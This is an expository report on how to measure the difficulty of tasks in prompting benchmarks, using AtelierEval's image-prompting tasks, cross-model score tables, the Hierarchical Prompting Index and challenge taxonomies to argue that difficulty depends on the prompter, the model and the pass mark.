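# Measuring task difficulty in benchmarks of prompting skill

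## What a prompting benchmark tests

A prompt is the written instruction given to a generative AI model. A language model responds with text, and a text-to-image model responds with a picture. The wording affects the result, sometimes a great deal, so writing prompts has become a skill. Language models now write prompts too. In ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the image model.

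A prompting benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring prompting skill. It scores the prompter, the person or language model that writes the prompt, by how well the resulting output meets a given aim. Benchmark builders can list what each task contains, but they have no agreed way to measure how hard it is. This gap is easiest to see in *AtelierEval* (2026), which compares people and language models as prompters for image models.

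### From intent to score

The test starts with an intent, which is the goal set for the task. The prompter turns the intent into a prompt, the image model turns the prompt into a picture, and a judge scores the picture against the intent.

In one *AtelierEval* task, a hotel chain wants art prints for its new Alpine location, on the theme of nature's majesty. The print should show mountains at sunset, with warm golden light, mist in the valleys and a sense of depth. It is for wealthy guests, so it should look expensive and peaceful, and pass for a high-end photograph. People, roads and buildings must not appear.

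The judge uses a checklist of six items for this task: mountains, a sunset, mist in the valleys, no human figures, no roads or buildings, and a photorealistic style. A second checklist has six matching items for the prompt itself, such as whether it mentions mist and whether it excludes people.

Much of the brief is background that should not appear in the picture, and the prompter has to notice this. Several prompters missed it and dwelt on the hotel commission, so SDXL, an older open-source image model, produced hotel interiors when the client wanted a landscape.

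The finished picture can't show whether the prompter or SDXL is at fault in that case, and the same question arises with other image models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment that asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture, with at least ten attempts each. The experiment randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3. As expected, the DALL-E 3 group came closer to the target. The researchers then reran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts on DALL-E 3. Changing the model alone produced 51 percent of the improvement. The other 49 percent came from the prompts, which people had changed once they saw what the newer model could do. Both models are long out of date and the split would surely differ today, but rerunning prompts on another model is still a good way to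 separate the prompter's contribution from the image model's.

### Three kinds of evaluation

*AtelierEval* compares its approach with two older ones and writes all three as formulas. $\mathcal{M}$ is an image model, $p$ is a prompt, $\mathcal{M}(p)$ is the picture the model makes from that prompt, $I$ is the intent, and $S$ is the score. In the formulas, avg means the average over whatever is written beneath it, and argmax means the option that scores highest.

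The most common kind of evaluation compares image models on fixed prompts:

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\mathcal{M}} \; \operatorname*{avg}_{p \in \mathcal{D}} \; S(\mathcal{M}(p), I_p)$$

This comparison runs the same collection of prompts $\mathcal{D}$ through every candidate model to see which has the best average. Each output is scored against the literal intent $I_p$, which is whatever the prompt expresses, so if the prompt for the hotel print forgets the mist, a picture with clear valleys loses nothing. *Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this sort, in which GPT Image 2 scores 64.69 overall and FLUX 2 Max 55.33 on one set of requests. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) argues that using the identical prompt is often unfair, since its wording may be close to the text that one model learned from and far from the other's, and recommends giving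 each model a prompt adapted to it. Someone then has to write the adapted prompts, which reintroduces the prompter's influence that the comparison was meant to exclude.

Prompt optimisation holds the image model still and looks for better wording:

$$p^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{p \in \mathcal{N}(p_{init})} \; S(\mathcal{M}(p), I)$$

The search starts from an existing prompt, $p_{init}$, considers only rewordings with nearly the same meaning, $\mathcal{N}(p_{init})$, and keeps the one that scores best. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one rewriter, a language model that must preserve every count, relationship, exclusion and piece of lettering in the original. The evaluator judges the picture against the original prompt and never sees the rewritten one. The method therefore treats the original prompt as the intent, and assumes that someone has already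 written a prompt an image model can use.

The third formula scores the prompter's policy, $\pi$, which is simply the prompter's way of getting from intents to prompts:

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi} \; \operatorname*{avg}_{I \in \mathcal{D}} \; \operatorname*{avg}_{\mathcal{M}} \; S(\mathcal{M}(\pi(I)), I)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a collection of intents. The prompter writes a prompt for each intent, several image models run it, and the formula averages the results over the models and then over the intents. A prompter who has learned the quirks of a single image model gains little, because the other models pull the average down. The formula therefore measures the ability to turn intents into prompts that work across image models, which *AtelierEval* calls prompting proficiency.

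In practice, the distinction between optimising prompts and testing prompters is less clear. Zhang and colleagues kept one image model frozen and changed only the program that rewrote users' requests. Unaltered requests scored 54.36, GPT-5.5's rewrites 60.10, and those of the researchers' own largest rewriter 62.17. These scores already rank prompters over many intents, but they come from one image model rather than an average over several. The researchers later partly addressed this by testing two of their rewriters on four more image models, and both beat the unaltered requests on all four. The remaining difference is mostly in the starting material. A prompt rewriter receives a usable but sparse prompt, while a prompting benchmark starts from a rambling brief, a page of requirements or a picture.

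The policy formula gives every intent the same weight, so the level of the scores depends on which intents the benchmark's builder chooses. If the collection is full of easy briefs, every prompter will score well.

### AtelierEval in outline

Experts wrote the benchmark's 360 tasks, 120 in each of three categories. Open-ended tasks, like the hotel print, give a vague brief. Constrained tasks list explicit requirements. One requires a four-panel comic strip with set colours, set captions and the same character in every panel. Imitation tasks show a target picture and require a prompt that would reproduce it. The experts composed the tasks from nine basic kinds of demand, called challenge primitives, such as an exact number of objects or an abstract mood.

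Prompters submit one text prompt for each task, without seeing a picture first. This isolates the step from intent to prompt but leaves out the trial and error through which the participants in the DALL-E experiment improved. Real users also work mostly by trial and error, and *AtelierEval* lists the single-attempt restriction among its limitations.

Eight language models and 48 people took the test. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, all three of which now have stronger successors. Half the people were novices and half were skilled users. The people could not use language models for help and did not know which image model would receive their prompts. Each person did 30 tasks, ten from each category, and each task received two attempts from novices and two from skilled users. This is enough data for averages over the whole benchmark, but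 very little for conclusions about any single task.

Every prompt then went to four image models: Gemini 3 Pro Image, GPT-Image-1, Flux.1 Pro and SDXL. The models differ in quality, and GPT-Image-1 also has its own language model that rewrites the incoming prompt, so a prompter's careful wording may be lost. Flux.1 Pro and SDXL have no such step. Each image model made four pictures from each prompt, and only the highest-scoring picture counted, to imitate a user who retries a few times. This scoring is generous, because a prompt that yields a fully correct picture half the time will yield at least one in four tries about 94 percent of the time.

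The objective score is the share of yes-or-no checklist items that the prompt or the picture satisfies. Each item has a version for the prompt and a version for the picture, so comparing the two shows whether a missing requirement was absent from the prompt or the image model failed to carry it out. Subjective scores, from 1 to 5, cover qualities that a checklist misses. Prompts are rated on clarity, detail, use of visual vocabulary and how well they make abstract wishes concrete. Pictures are rated on mood, composition, colour and lighting, and freedom from technical flaws, except in imitation tasks, where they are meant only to resemble the target.

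A language model does the judging, guided by example prompts and pictures that experts have rated. On a validation set of 360 prompt-picture pairs, its subjective scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.83 among the experts. Its checklist verdicts were right 95.5 percent of the time. Judging errors are therefore a modest concern compared with the question of what the tasks require.

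### The same skill with text prompts

The policy formula also describes a test of people or programs that write prompts for language models, if we replace the image model with a language model and the picture with an answer.

In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had twenty people write and revise prompts that told a language model how to label the sentiment of tweets. The participants had no correct labels to check against. After four or more rounds of revision, only nine had improved the accuracy of the labels. The researchers describe prompting ability as hard to measure and therefore understudied.

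On the machine side, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, trained a fairly small language model, with 9 billion parameters, to write prompts for another language model. It reads ten records of the other model's attempts, each with the question, the answer and whether the answer was right, and then writes one prompt for reuse on every question of that type. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathrm{Acc}(p) = \operatorname*{avg}_{q} \; \operatorname*{avg}_{y \text{ given } p(q)} \; R(q, y)$$

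where $q$ is a question, $p(q)$ the prompt with the question inserted, $y$ an answer that the other model gives to it, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is the expected share of correct answers under the prompt. On a collection of puzzles named Enigmata, the small model's prompts led to 51.6 percent correct answers, against 44.8 percent for prompts by gpt-5.6-sol and 41.4 percent for prompts by claude-opus-5, both far larger. It also led on a set of hard reasoning problems. On block-stacking plans claude-opus-5 stayed well ahead, with 58.1 percent to 46.6.

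The trained prompter's advantage did not carry over evenly to other models. On Enigmata, its prompts raised the score of a larger model from the same family as the model it had trained with by 12.3 points on average, but lowered gemma-4-26b's score by 3.4 points. Ranking prompters by their results with one receiving model can therefore mislead, which is why the policy formula includes an inner average.

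Singhal and colleagues also discarded training questions that the receiving model always got right or always got wrong, regardless of the prompt. For some benchmarks, this removed up to half of the training data. A question that the model gets wrong with every prompt is as hard as a question can be, but it can't be used to measure prompting skill. A prompting benchmark therefore needs questions whose difficulty can be overcome by better prompting.

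### Complexity and difficulty

*AtelierEval* acknowledges in its limitations section that difficulty in text-to-image prompting "lacks a widely accepted objective metric". Earlier work usually describes tasks by the types or number of challenges in them, but neither reliably shows which tasks are harder for humans or for models. The benchmark therefore balances and reports its challenge primitives instead of modeling difficulty.

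Which of two tasks more people would fail cannot be judged from the number of checklist items alone. The comic strip looks harder than the hotel print because it has 21 items and the print has six. But the strip's requirements are stated outright, and a patient prompter can copy them down one by one. The print requires the prompter to work out what "majesty" should look like and to leave the hotel out.

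In this report, task complexity is a property of the task as written, namely how many parts it has and how they interact. Task difficulty is how likely a given group of prompters is to fail the task under given conditions.

Researchers outside AI have long distinguished a task's difficulty from its complexity, though the two have long been confused. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, note that researchers sometimes use the terms interchangeably, and cite a 2012 review that found 24 definitions of complexity. Their example of a task that is difficult but not complex is learning the symbols of the periodic table. There are many symbols, but a student can learn them one at a time, because knowing that Na is sodium does not depend on knowing that Cl is chlorine. Solving $3x = 9$ involves far less material, but a beginner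 has to hold all of it in mind at once.

Chen and colleagues also include the learner's knowledge in complexity itself, because what is complex for a novice may be simple for an expert. That is plainly true, but for benchmarks it seems better to put this variation under difficulty. Otherwise nobody could describe a task's complexity without knowing who would attempt it. The narrower usage has precedent. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial work, also finds no universally accepted definition of complexity, but it separates objective complexity, which one can count in advance, from subjective complexity, which depends on the person.

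A larger puzzle can be easier than a smaller one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro on a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of characters must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With room for four in the boat, the model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs, which can take up to 200 correct moves. With room for three, a version with only five pairs was among the hardest in the experiment. The researchers attribute this to the smaller boat, which leaves very few workable sequences of moves. Counting pairs would therefore rank the two versions in the wrong order, although the five-pair puzzle is arguably the more complex one in another sense, because the smaller boat makes its parts interact more.

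Current work on language models still uses "complexity" and "difficulty" loosely. *LLM Complexity* (2026) uses "complexity" for a quantity computed from models' accuracy and the amount of text they generate to reach an answer. That quantity describes how models perform on a problem, so in the terms above it measures difficulty. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) is closer to the usage here. It defines a problem's difficulty as the least reasoning a model needs to reach the correct answer, and states that the value depends on both the model and the problem.

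The hotel brief has the same complexity for every reader, but its difficulty may differ between novices and skilled users. Its difficulty may also change with the image model. Over the whole benchmark, pictures made from GPT-5.2's plain prompts met 73 percent of the checklist items on Gemini 3 Pro Image and 54 percent on SDXL. Difficulty also depends on how failure is defined, since missing one item of six is a failure under a strict rule but a good result under a lenient one.

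## Deciding whose difficulty is meant, and why no single number fits

No single number can serve as the difficulty of a prompting task, because which of two tasks is harder can change with the prompter, the image model or the marking. Benchmark builders can still measure difficulty, but they have to say for whom and under what conditions.

### A definition in four parts

Difficulty is the chance that a prompter from a stated group misses a stated score, with a stated image model and a stated scorer. In symbols,

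$$D(c) = \Pr_{\pi \in G}\left[\, S(\mathcal{M}(\pi(I)), I) < c \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ is now a prompter chosen at random from the group $G$, $c$ is the pass mark, and the other symbols mean what they did in the policy formula.

If 15 of 20 novices using SDXL meet less than 80 percent of a task's checklist, the task's difficulty for novices is about 0.75 at that pass mark. The figure may be quite wrong for another group, image model or judge, so a report should state all three, along with the number of pictures per prompt.

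With two attempts per group, a failure rate for a single task in *AtelierEval* could only come out as 0, 0.5 or 1. The benchmark publishes average scores for each category instead. These are still usable, because of a standard identity for scores that run from 0 to 1:

$$1 - \operatorname{avg} S = \int_0^1 D(c)\, dc$$

The left side is the average share of checklist items missed, and the right side is the difficulty averaged over every possible pass mark. If a prompter meets 46.8 percent of a category's items on average, the category's difficulty for that prompter, averaged over pass marks, is 0.532.

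### The same prompts with four image models

*AtelierEval* tested language models under two sets of instructions. The plain set just asked for a prompt. The "skilled" set told the model to follow a professional's procedure, which for imitation tasks included counting the objects in the target picture and checking the draft against the picture.

The table gives the percentage of picture checklist items that GPT-5.2 met under the skilled instructions. Every row uses the same prompts.

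| Image model | Open-ended | Constrained | Imitation | Imitation minus constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 94.4 | 46.8 | 79.2 | 32.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.5 | 48.1 | 76.5 | 28.4 |
| Flux.1 Pro | 90.1 | 38.5 | 57.9 | 19.4 |
| SDXL | 85.7 | 34.1 | 37.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation tasks look easier than constrained ones by 32.4 points with Gemini 3 Pro Image, but changing only the image model to SDXL shrinks the gap to 3.8 points.

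The scores for the prompts themselves help to explain this. On imitation tasks, GPT-5.2's prompts met 64.6 percent of the prompt checklist, but the SDXL pictures met only 37.9 percent of theirs. These tasks were hard with SDXL largely because SDXL evidently lost much of what the prompts described. On constrained tasks, the prompts met only 35.6 percent and the SDXL pictures 34.1 percent, so the difficulty came largely from requirements missing from the prompts. The comparison is rough, since an image model sometimes supplies an item that the prompt never mentioned. Gemini 3 Pro Image must have done so on imitation tasks, where its pictures scored higher than the prompts.

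For the constrained tasks, the researchers also pasted the task description straight into two of the image models, without a prompter. GPT-Image-1 met 69.6 percent of the items this way and Flux.1 Pro met 32.2 percent. GPT-5.2's prompts therefore made the results much worse on GPT-Image-1 and slightly better on Flux.1 Pro. *AtelierEval* attributes the drop to a conflict between the prompter's reasoning and GPT-Image-1's own rewriting of prompts. The missing requirements look like at least as good an explanation. Either way, a builder who tested only with GPT-Image-1 might conclude that copying the task description earns a better score on these tasks than writing a prompt.

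The gap between GPT-5.2's scores in the two categories narrowed, but their order stayed the same. The order reversed for Qwen-3-VL-8B, a small open model. Under the same skilled instructions, it scored 46.1 on constrained tasks and 56.4 on imitation tasks with Gemini 3 Pro Image, but 30.5 and 20.5 with SDXL. Eight language models, each tested under both sets of instructions, make 16 cases. Imitation tasks were easier in all 16 with Gemini 3 Pro Image, while constrained tasks were easier in five of them with SDXL.

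These are averages over 120 tasks per category. They show that whole categories can swap places in the difficulty ranking, so individual tasks probably do too.

### Changing the group, the scorer or the pass mark

Which category is harder can differ between two language models even when everything else stays fixed. With SDXL and the skilled instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-3-VL-8B scored almost the same on constrained tasks, at 31.3 and 30.5. On imitation tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40.4 and Qwen-3-VL-8B scored 20.5, so imitation was the easier category for Gemini and the harder one for Qwen. Differences between people and language models can be even larger.

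How difficult a task appears also depends on the scoring method. Skilled users' prompts met 92.3 percent of the prompt checklist for open-ended tasks and 78.1 percent for constrained tasks, which makes the open-ended tasks look easier. But the same judge gave the prompts for constrained tasks higher quality ratings, at 4.05 out of 5 against 3.65. The skilled users had evidently covered the necessary content of the open-ended briefs without writing especially good prompts for them. The ratings may not be fully comparable, because the judge works from different example prompts in each category, but a benchmark builder who relied on them would still conclude that the constrained tasks were easier.

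Changing the pass mark can reverse which of two tasks is harder, even when the prompter and the tasks stay the same. The hotel print has six checklist items and the comic strip has 21. Real checklist items aren't independent, but suppose a prompter has a 95 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. If passing means meeting every item, the prompter fails the print 26 percent of the time and the strip 66 percent of the time. If passing means meeting at least 80 percent of the items, one miss is allowed on the print and four on the strip. The failure rates then fall to 3.3 percent for the print and 0.3 percent for the strip, which makes the print the harder task.

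Some comparisons hold across all the prompters and image models tested. *AtelierEval* reports 72 sets of picture checklist scores, covering eight language models under both sets of instructions and two groups of people, each paired with four image models. Open-ended tasks score highest in every set, so a builder can fairly call them the easiest category by that measure, for the prompters and image models in the study. But no complete ranking of the categories holds for all of them.

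### What an accepted metric would have to do

To replace the four-part definition with one objective number per task, a metric would need four properties:

- Anyone can compute it from the task alone, before a prompter has tried it.
- It puts tasks in the same order for all prompters.
- It predicts results on new tasks.
- It keeps its meaning as models change.

The number of words in the brief has three of these properties, because it requires no test results, is the same for everybody, and will be the same in ten years. But few people would trust it to predict who fails.

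With SDXL, imitation tasks are harder than constrained ones for Qwen-3-VL-8B, but easier for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A metric that ranks the two kinds of task in the same order for all prompters will therefore be wrong about one of these models, and more data or a better formula can't fix this. Its builder has to either give up the common order or accept some wrong predictions. One compromise is to rank two tasks only when their order is the same for all prompters. Another is to predict the average difficulty for a stated population and accept that some members will differ.

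A metric computed from the task alone also can't account for differences between image models, because the brief or target picture is the same whichever model receives the prompt. Yet GPT-5.2's imitation score was 41 points lower with SDXL than with Gemini 3 Pro Image. At best, such a metric could predict which tasks will be harder than others, and someone would still have to run the image model to find out how hard they are.

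Measures based on results have the opposite weakness. A failure rate for novices using SDXL in 2026 will still have a clear meaning in 2030, but by then hardly anyone may care about it. Updating the group and the image model keeps the number relevant but makes it hard to compare with earlier numbers. Item response theory, which estimates ability and difficulty together from results, can put tasks on a common scale, but its estimates still depend on who took the test.

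Each of the four properties is reasonable to want, but they conflict. A metric could have all four if prompters differed only in general skill and new image models improved every task without changing their order of difficulty, but *AtelierEval*'s results don't fit that pattern.

### Measuring the task by itself

Researchers who study work and learning have spent decades on the part of task difficulty that doesn't depend on the person. Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) describes every task in terms of its products, the acts required to make them and the information cues that guide those acts. From these it derives component, coordinative and dynamic complexity, with indexes for calculating them. Chen and colleagues summarise the model as covering the number of distinct acts and cues, the relations among acts, cues and products, and outside factors that affect those relations.

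The comic strip shows how this would work for prompting. Its captions, colours and panels are components that can be counted. Keeping the same character in all four panels requires coordination, because a change to the character in one panel affects the other three. The dynamic part would matter if the client changed the brief halfway through, which can't happen in a test with a single attempt.

In 1988, Campbell proposed a different set of four attributes: the number of possible ways to reach the desired outcome, the number of desired outcomes, the conflicts among outcomes, and how clear the connection is between an approach and its outcome. These attributes suit the hotel print better because many different landscapes could express majesty and the prompter can't be sure which words will produce one, and a count of components would miss most of that.

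A benchmark builder could in principle use either model to calculate a task's difficulty before anyone takes the test. Chen and colleagues accept that such objective measures are easier to define precisely, but see their objectivity as a flaw because the measures ignore what the learner knows. Only two of the 24 definitions they cite consider that knowledge.

Their own measure counts the elements a person must keep in mind at once. A beginner in English may see "dog" as three elements, one for each letter, while a fluent reader sees one. By their count, the equation $3x = 9$ has 15 interacting elements for a beginner and fewer for an experienced student. The count also depends on the method used to solve the equation. They cite an experiment in which students who learned to move a term across the equals sign and reverse its sign had less trouble than students who learned to apply the same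 operation to both sides. The equations were the same, but the first method involves fewer elements.

This kind of element count predicts more because it accounts for what the person knows, but that also means nobody can calculate it from the task alone. Chen and colleagues say that the builder must estimate the person's knowledge from a teacher's judgement or a knowledge test. A builder of a prompting benchmark would similarly need to find out whether someone already knows how to describe lighting or composition before counting the separate demands a brief makes on them.

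Research on second-language teaching distinguishes a task's complexity from its difficulty. In *The Cognition Hypothesis, Task Design, and Adult Task-Based Language Learning*, Robinson (2003) uses "complexity" for the task's mental demands, such as how much reasoning it requires or how many steps a learner must manage at once. "Difficulty" is the learner's perception of the task, which depends on abilities and on feelings such as anxiety. A third group of factors, "conditions", includes whether information flows one way or both ways between partners. A prompting benchmark needs a similar distinction, although Robinson's difficulty is a perception, and a prompter can find a task easy and still fail it.

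In an earlier experiment, Robinson (2001), in *Task complexity, task difficulty, and task production*, tested the separation by having pairs of learners give and follow directions on a simple and a complex version of a map task. Learners rated the complex version as significantly more stressful. Whether they gave or followed the directions also significantly affected their difficulty ratings, but doing the simple version first did not. So complexity did affect perceived difficulty, but two people working on the same map could still rate it differently because they had different roles.

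Robinson's hypothesis also implies that differences in ability should separate learners more as tasks grow more complex. If that holds for prompting, complex tasks will be useful for telling prompters apart, but they will also be the hardest tasks to give a single difficulty rating that fits everyone.

Complexity measures can't replace failure rates, but they are worth keeping because they can help explain why a task is hard. *Beyond Psychometrics* (Beckmann, Birney and Goode, 2017) treats complexity as the demands that the task and the situation impose, and difficulty as a person's level of success in dealing with them. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* points out that difficulty in this sense explains nothing by itself, since it is circular to say that a task is hard because few people pass it. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* makes the same objection to ranking test questions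 by how many people solve them. A non-circular explanation has to refer to features of the task and the circumstances. In prompting, the circumstances include the image model, so a prompter might fail with a long caption on SDXL but have no trouble with it on a newer system.

### The Hierarchical Prompting Index

The strongest candidate for a standard number is the Hierarchical Prompting Index, which *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy* (Budagam, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) offers as a "standardized metric for task complexity". It measures how elaborate a prompt a language model needs to answer a question correctly.

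The procedure uses five prompting strategies, arranged from least to most demanding:

1. Give the model a role, such as "expert mathematician".
2. Ask it to think step by step.
3. Show it three worked examples.
4. Break the question into smaller ones, from easiest to hardest.
5. Supply background knowledge that another model has written.

The model starts at level 1 and moves up until it answers correctly. The level at which it succeeds becomes the question's score. If it fails at all five, the question scores 5 plus a penalty $h$ based on human ratings of the whole dataset. The index is the average over $n$ questions:

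$$\mathrm{HPI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} \text{first level that works} \\ 5 + h \text{ if none works} \end{cases}$$

To set the penalty, people rated about 5 percent of each dataset from 1 to 5 on how much recall, understanding, analysis and application it requires.

One advantage of the index is that it separates questions a model answers at once from those it answers only after careful guidance, which ordinary accuracy treats as equally easy. It is also unusually relevant to prompting skill, because the questions a model fails at level 1 but answers correctly at a later level are the ones on which better prompting helps. When GPT-4o ranked the five strategies by how demanding they are, its order matched that of the human raters.

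The published results let us test directly whether the index is a property of the dataset or of the model. The table covers five of the seven datasets, and higher numbers mean greater difficulty. The last column is the human rating used for the penalty.

| Dataset | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 7B | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true-or-false reading questions) | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.71 |
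| CSQA (common sense) | 1.65 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 2.52 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1.71 | 1.35 | 6.70 | 2.14 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 1.81 | 1.84 | 2.93 | 3.03 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.25 | 1.04 | 3.71 | 4.68 |

GPT-4o's order matches the human one except that CSQA and GSM8k are reversed. But HumanEval, the hardest of the five for GPT-4o, is the easiest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GSM8k is by far the hardest for Gemma 7B, a small model. These models are all long out of date, but using newer ones wouldn't solve the problem, because the numbers would change again.

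A difficulty score averaged over several models still depends on which models are included. Budagam and colleagues call GSM8k the most complex of the reasoning and coding datasets, with an average of 3.20 over seven models. Much of that average comes from Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which failed most of the questions, and each failure scores 7.14. Without those two models, the GSM8k average falls to 2.12, below MMLU's 2.26.

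The pass mark has a similar effect. On SamSum, a set of chat conversations to summarise, the researchers count a summary as successful when its overlap with a reference summary reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 moves Gemma 7B's index from 3.31 to 5.03, which makes SamSum harder for that model than HumanEval, whose index is 3.71, instead of easier. GPT-4o's SamSum index barely changes, from 1.11 to 1.21.

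The levels may also measure the effect of retrying. The models produced their answers with some randomness, so a model that fails at level 1 and succeeds at level 2 may have needed a second try more than better instructions. Repeating level 1 several times would show how much of the index is due to retries, but the procedure goes straight to the next level.

Budagam and colleagues also tried choosing the level from the question alone. Llama-3 8B acted as the selector, reading each question and picking a strategy, with up to five picks if the answer was wrong. When Llama-3 8B also answered the questions, it was less accurate than when it worked through the levels in order, falling from 99.3 to 88.6 percent on BoolQ and from 84.8 to 59.5 percent on CSQA. The selector sometimes picked a level that didn't exist. A current model would surely do better, so the experiment doesn't show that prediction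 from the text is impossible, but it leaves the index without a working way to rate a question before a model has attempted it.

The index measures difficulty for a specific language model, using a specific ladder of prompts, scorer and pass mark. Budagam and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they describe a low index as a sign that the model is good at the task. The index is a reasonable tool for studying how much prompting a particular model needs, but it can't serve as the standard metric that *AtelierEval* found missing.

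### Choosing the conditions

Benchmark designers should choose the group that fits the benchmark's purpose. A course that teaches beginners to use one image model needs failure rates for beginners using that model. A benchmark for ranking language models needs failure rates for a range of current models, including some strong ones, because a task that only weak models fail won't help rank the strong ones.

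It seems best for builders who test on several image models to publish the result for each model, not just the average, and let readers apply their own weights. For GPT-5.2's prompts in the earlier table, the average gap between imitation and constrained tasks is 21.0 points, which is close to the gap with Flux.1 Pro but far from the gap with Gemini 3 Pro Image or SDXL. The average also weights all four image models equally. If nine in ten users had Gemini 3 Pro Image and the rest had SDXL, the appropriate figure would be 29.5 points.

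The pass mark depends on what the client can use. A comic strip with one misspelled caption has to be redone, so a strict rule makes sense. A hotel would probably still hang a print with slightly less mist than the brief asked for, so the rule there can be looser.

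## Sorting tasks by the kind of challenge

Benchmark builders have to choose tasks before people or models have taken the test, so they don't yet have failure rates to measure difficulty. Most builders instead sort candidate tasks by the type of challenge they contain. They write a taxonomy, a list of defined types, and label each task with every type that applies. A type has to describe what the task demands, such as "requires an exact number of objects", so "hard" doesn't count as one.

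Builders have good reasons to prefer such labels to a difficulty scale. They can assign the labels from the brief alone, with little effort. A second reader can check them, because a brief either fixes the number of panels or doesn't. When a score is poor, the labels help builders see which kind of demand caused it.

### Where the practice comes from

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), an early benchmark for image models, sorts 553 prompts into six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and attribute binding. Attribute binding here means giving each of two objects its own colour. The prompts follow fixed templates, and software checks the pictures.

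The researchers tested three sizes of an image model named IF, and the overall score rose from 0.52 for the smallest to 0.61 for the largest. Attribute binding improved from 0.14 to 0.35, but position only went from 0.10 to 0.13. Sorting the prompts into easy, medium and hard would not have shown this difference. The researchers concluded that a larger image model may not be enough for some abilities, which may need different training data or a better text encoder, the part that reads the prompt.

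*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider set of eight subcategories, with 1,000 prompts each. Three cover binding colour, shape or texture to the right object. Three cover relationships (two-dimensional layout, depth, and interactions such as holding or looking at something). The other two are numeracy and "complex compositions", for prompts with more than two objects or more than two of the other subcategories. This last subcategory is defined by how much a prompt contains rather than by the kind of demand it makes, so it adds a rough measure of difficulty to the taxonomy.

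Later text benchmarks followed the example of IFEval, which *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes as 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a program can check. *LIFT* criticises these constraints as mostly about wording and format. Taxonomies often have this weakness because their builders tend to include what they can easily check.

The practice continues. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) argue that image models make such diverse errors that comparing them requires a hierarchy of failure types. A prompting benchmark also needs categories for interpreting a client's brief, which these image benchmarks lack.

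### Building the list

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), which tests whether language models obey instructions about the code they write, describes a sensible way to sort those instructions. Its builders collected instruction types from earlier benchmarks, looked for naturally occurring demands in real prompts that users had shared, and merged the results into nine categories and 27 narrower types. They then assigned each type a checker, either a program or a language model acting as judge.

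*AtelierEval* started from common failures in image generation and divided them into semantic primitives, where the prompter must interpret what the client means, and constraint primitives, where the prompter must get explicit demands into the picture. The examples below come from the hotel print and the comic strip.

| Primitive | What the task contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S1 Abstract intent | A mood or idea to make visible | "Majesty of Nature" |
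| S2 Audience intent | A wish expressed through who the picture is for | High-end hotel guests |
| S3 Implicit style | A style or medium that the brief implies | The look of a professional photograph |
| S4 Semantic negation | Things that should not appear | No people or roads |
| C1 Attribute binding | A property that belongs to a particular object | A red alarm clock |
| C2 Spatial relation | An explicit position or layout | Captions below the panels |
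| C3 Quantity | An exact number | Four panels |
| C4 Text | Exact words and spelling | "Panel 3: Stretch" |
| C5 Hard constraint | A rule for the whole picture, without exceptions | Only black, blue, red and white |

The benchmark also has 24 tags for subject and style, such as typography or horror. The builders use these only to check that the tasks cover a wide range of real uses. The tags can still matter for the scores, because 76 of the 120 constrained tasks are tagged typography, compared with six of the open-ended ones. If an image model is bad at lettering, prompters will seem worse at constrained tasks in general than they are.

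### Taking two tasks apart

The hotel brief contains all four semantic primitives and none of the constraint primitives. "Majesty of Nature" and the wish for something premium and peaceful count as abstract intent. The high-end guests count as audience intent, the photographic look as implicit style, and the ban on people, roads and buildings as semantic negation.

*AtelierEval* lists the failures to expect from each type. A prompter who overlooks the abstract intent gets a generic mountain photo, and one who overlooks the negation gets an image with cabins, hiking trails or people.

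The comic strip contains all five constraint primitives. Attribute binding covers the character's black hair and blue shirt, and the red clock. Spatial relation covers the row of panels, the order of events and the position of the captions. Quantity covers the four equal panels and the reappearance of the same character in each. The captions are text, and the four-colour palette and the ban on speech bubbles are hard constraints. The strip should also be "relatable and clean" for general readers, which counts as abstract and audience intent, though the brief is plain enough to need little interpretation here. Typical failures are a shirt that changes colour, a wrong number of panels, a misspelled caption or a stray speech bubble.

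The labels fit the checklists less well. Three of the hotel print's six items check for mountains, a sunset and mist, which belong to none of the nine primitives because they are simply things the brief requests. No item covers majesty or the wealthy audience, which account for much of the prompting skill in this task and show up only in the subjective ratings. In the comic strip, 17 of the 21 items match a constraint primitive. Five test spatial relation, four test text, three each test attribute binding and quantity, and two test hard constraints. The other four concern the presence of the clock and the mug, and the drawing style. A builder who wants to know which type of demand failed should therefore label each checklist item and each rating, as well as the task.

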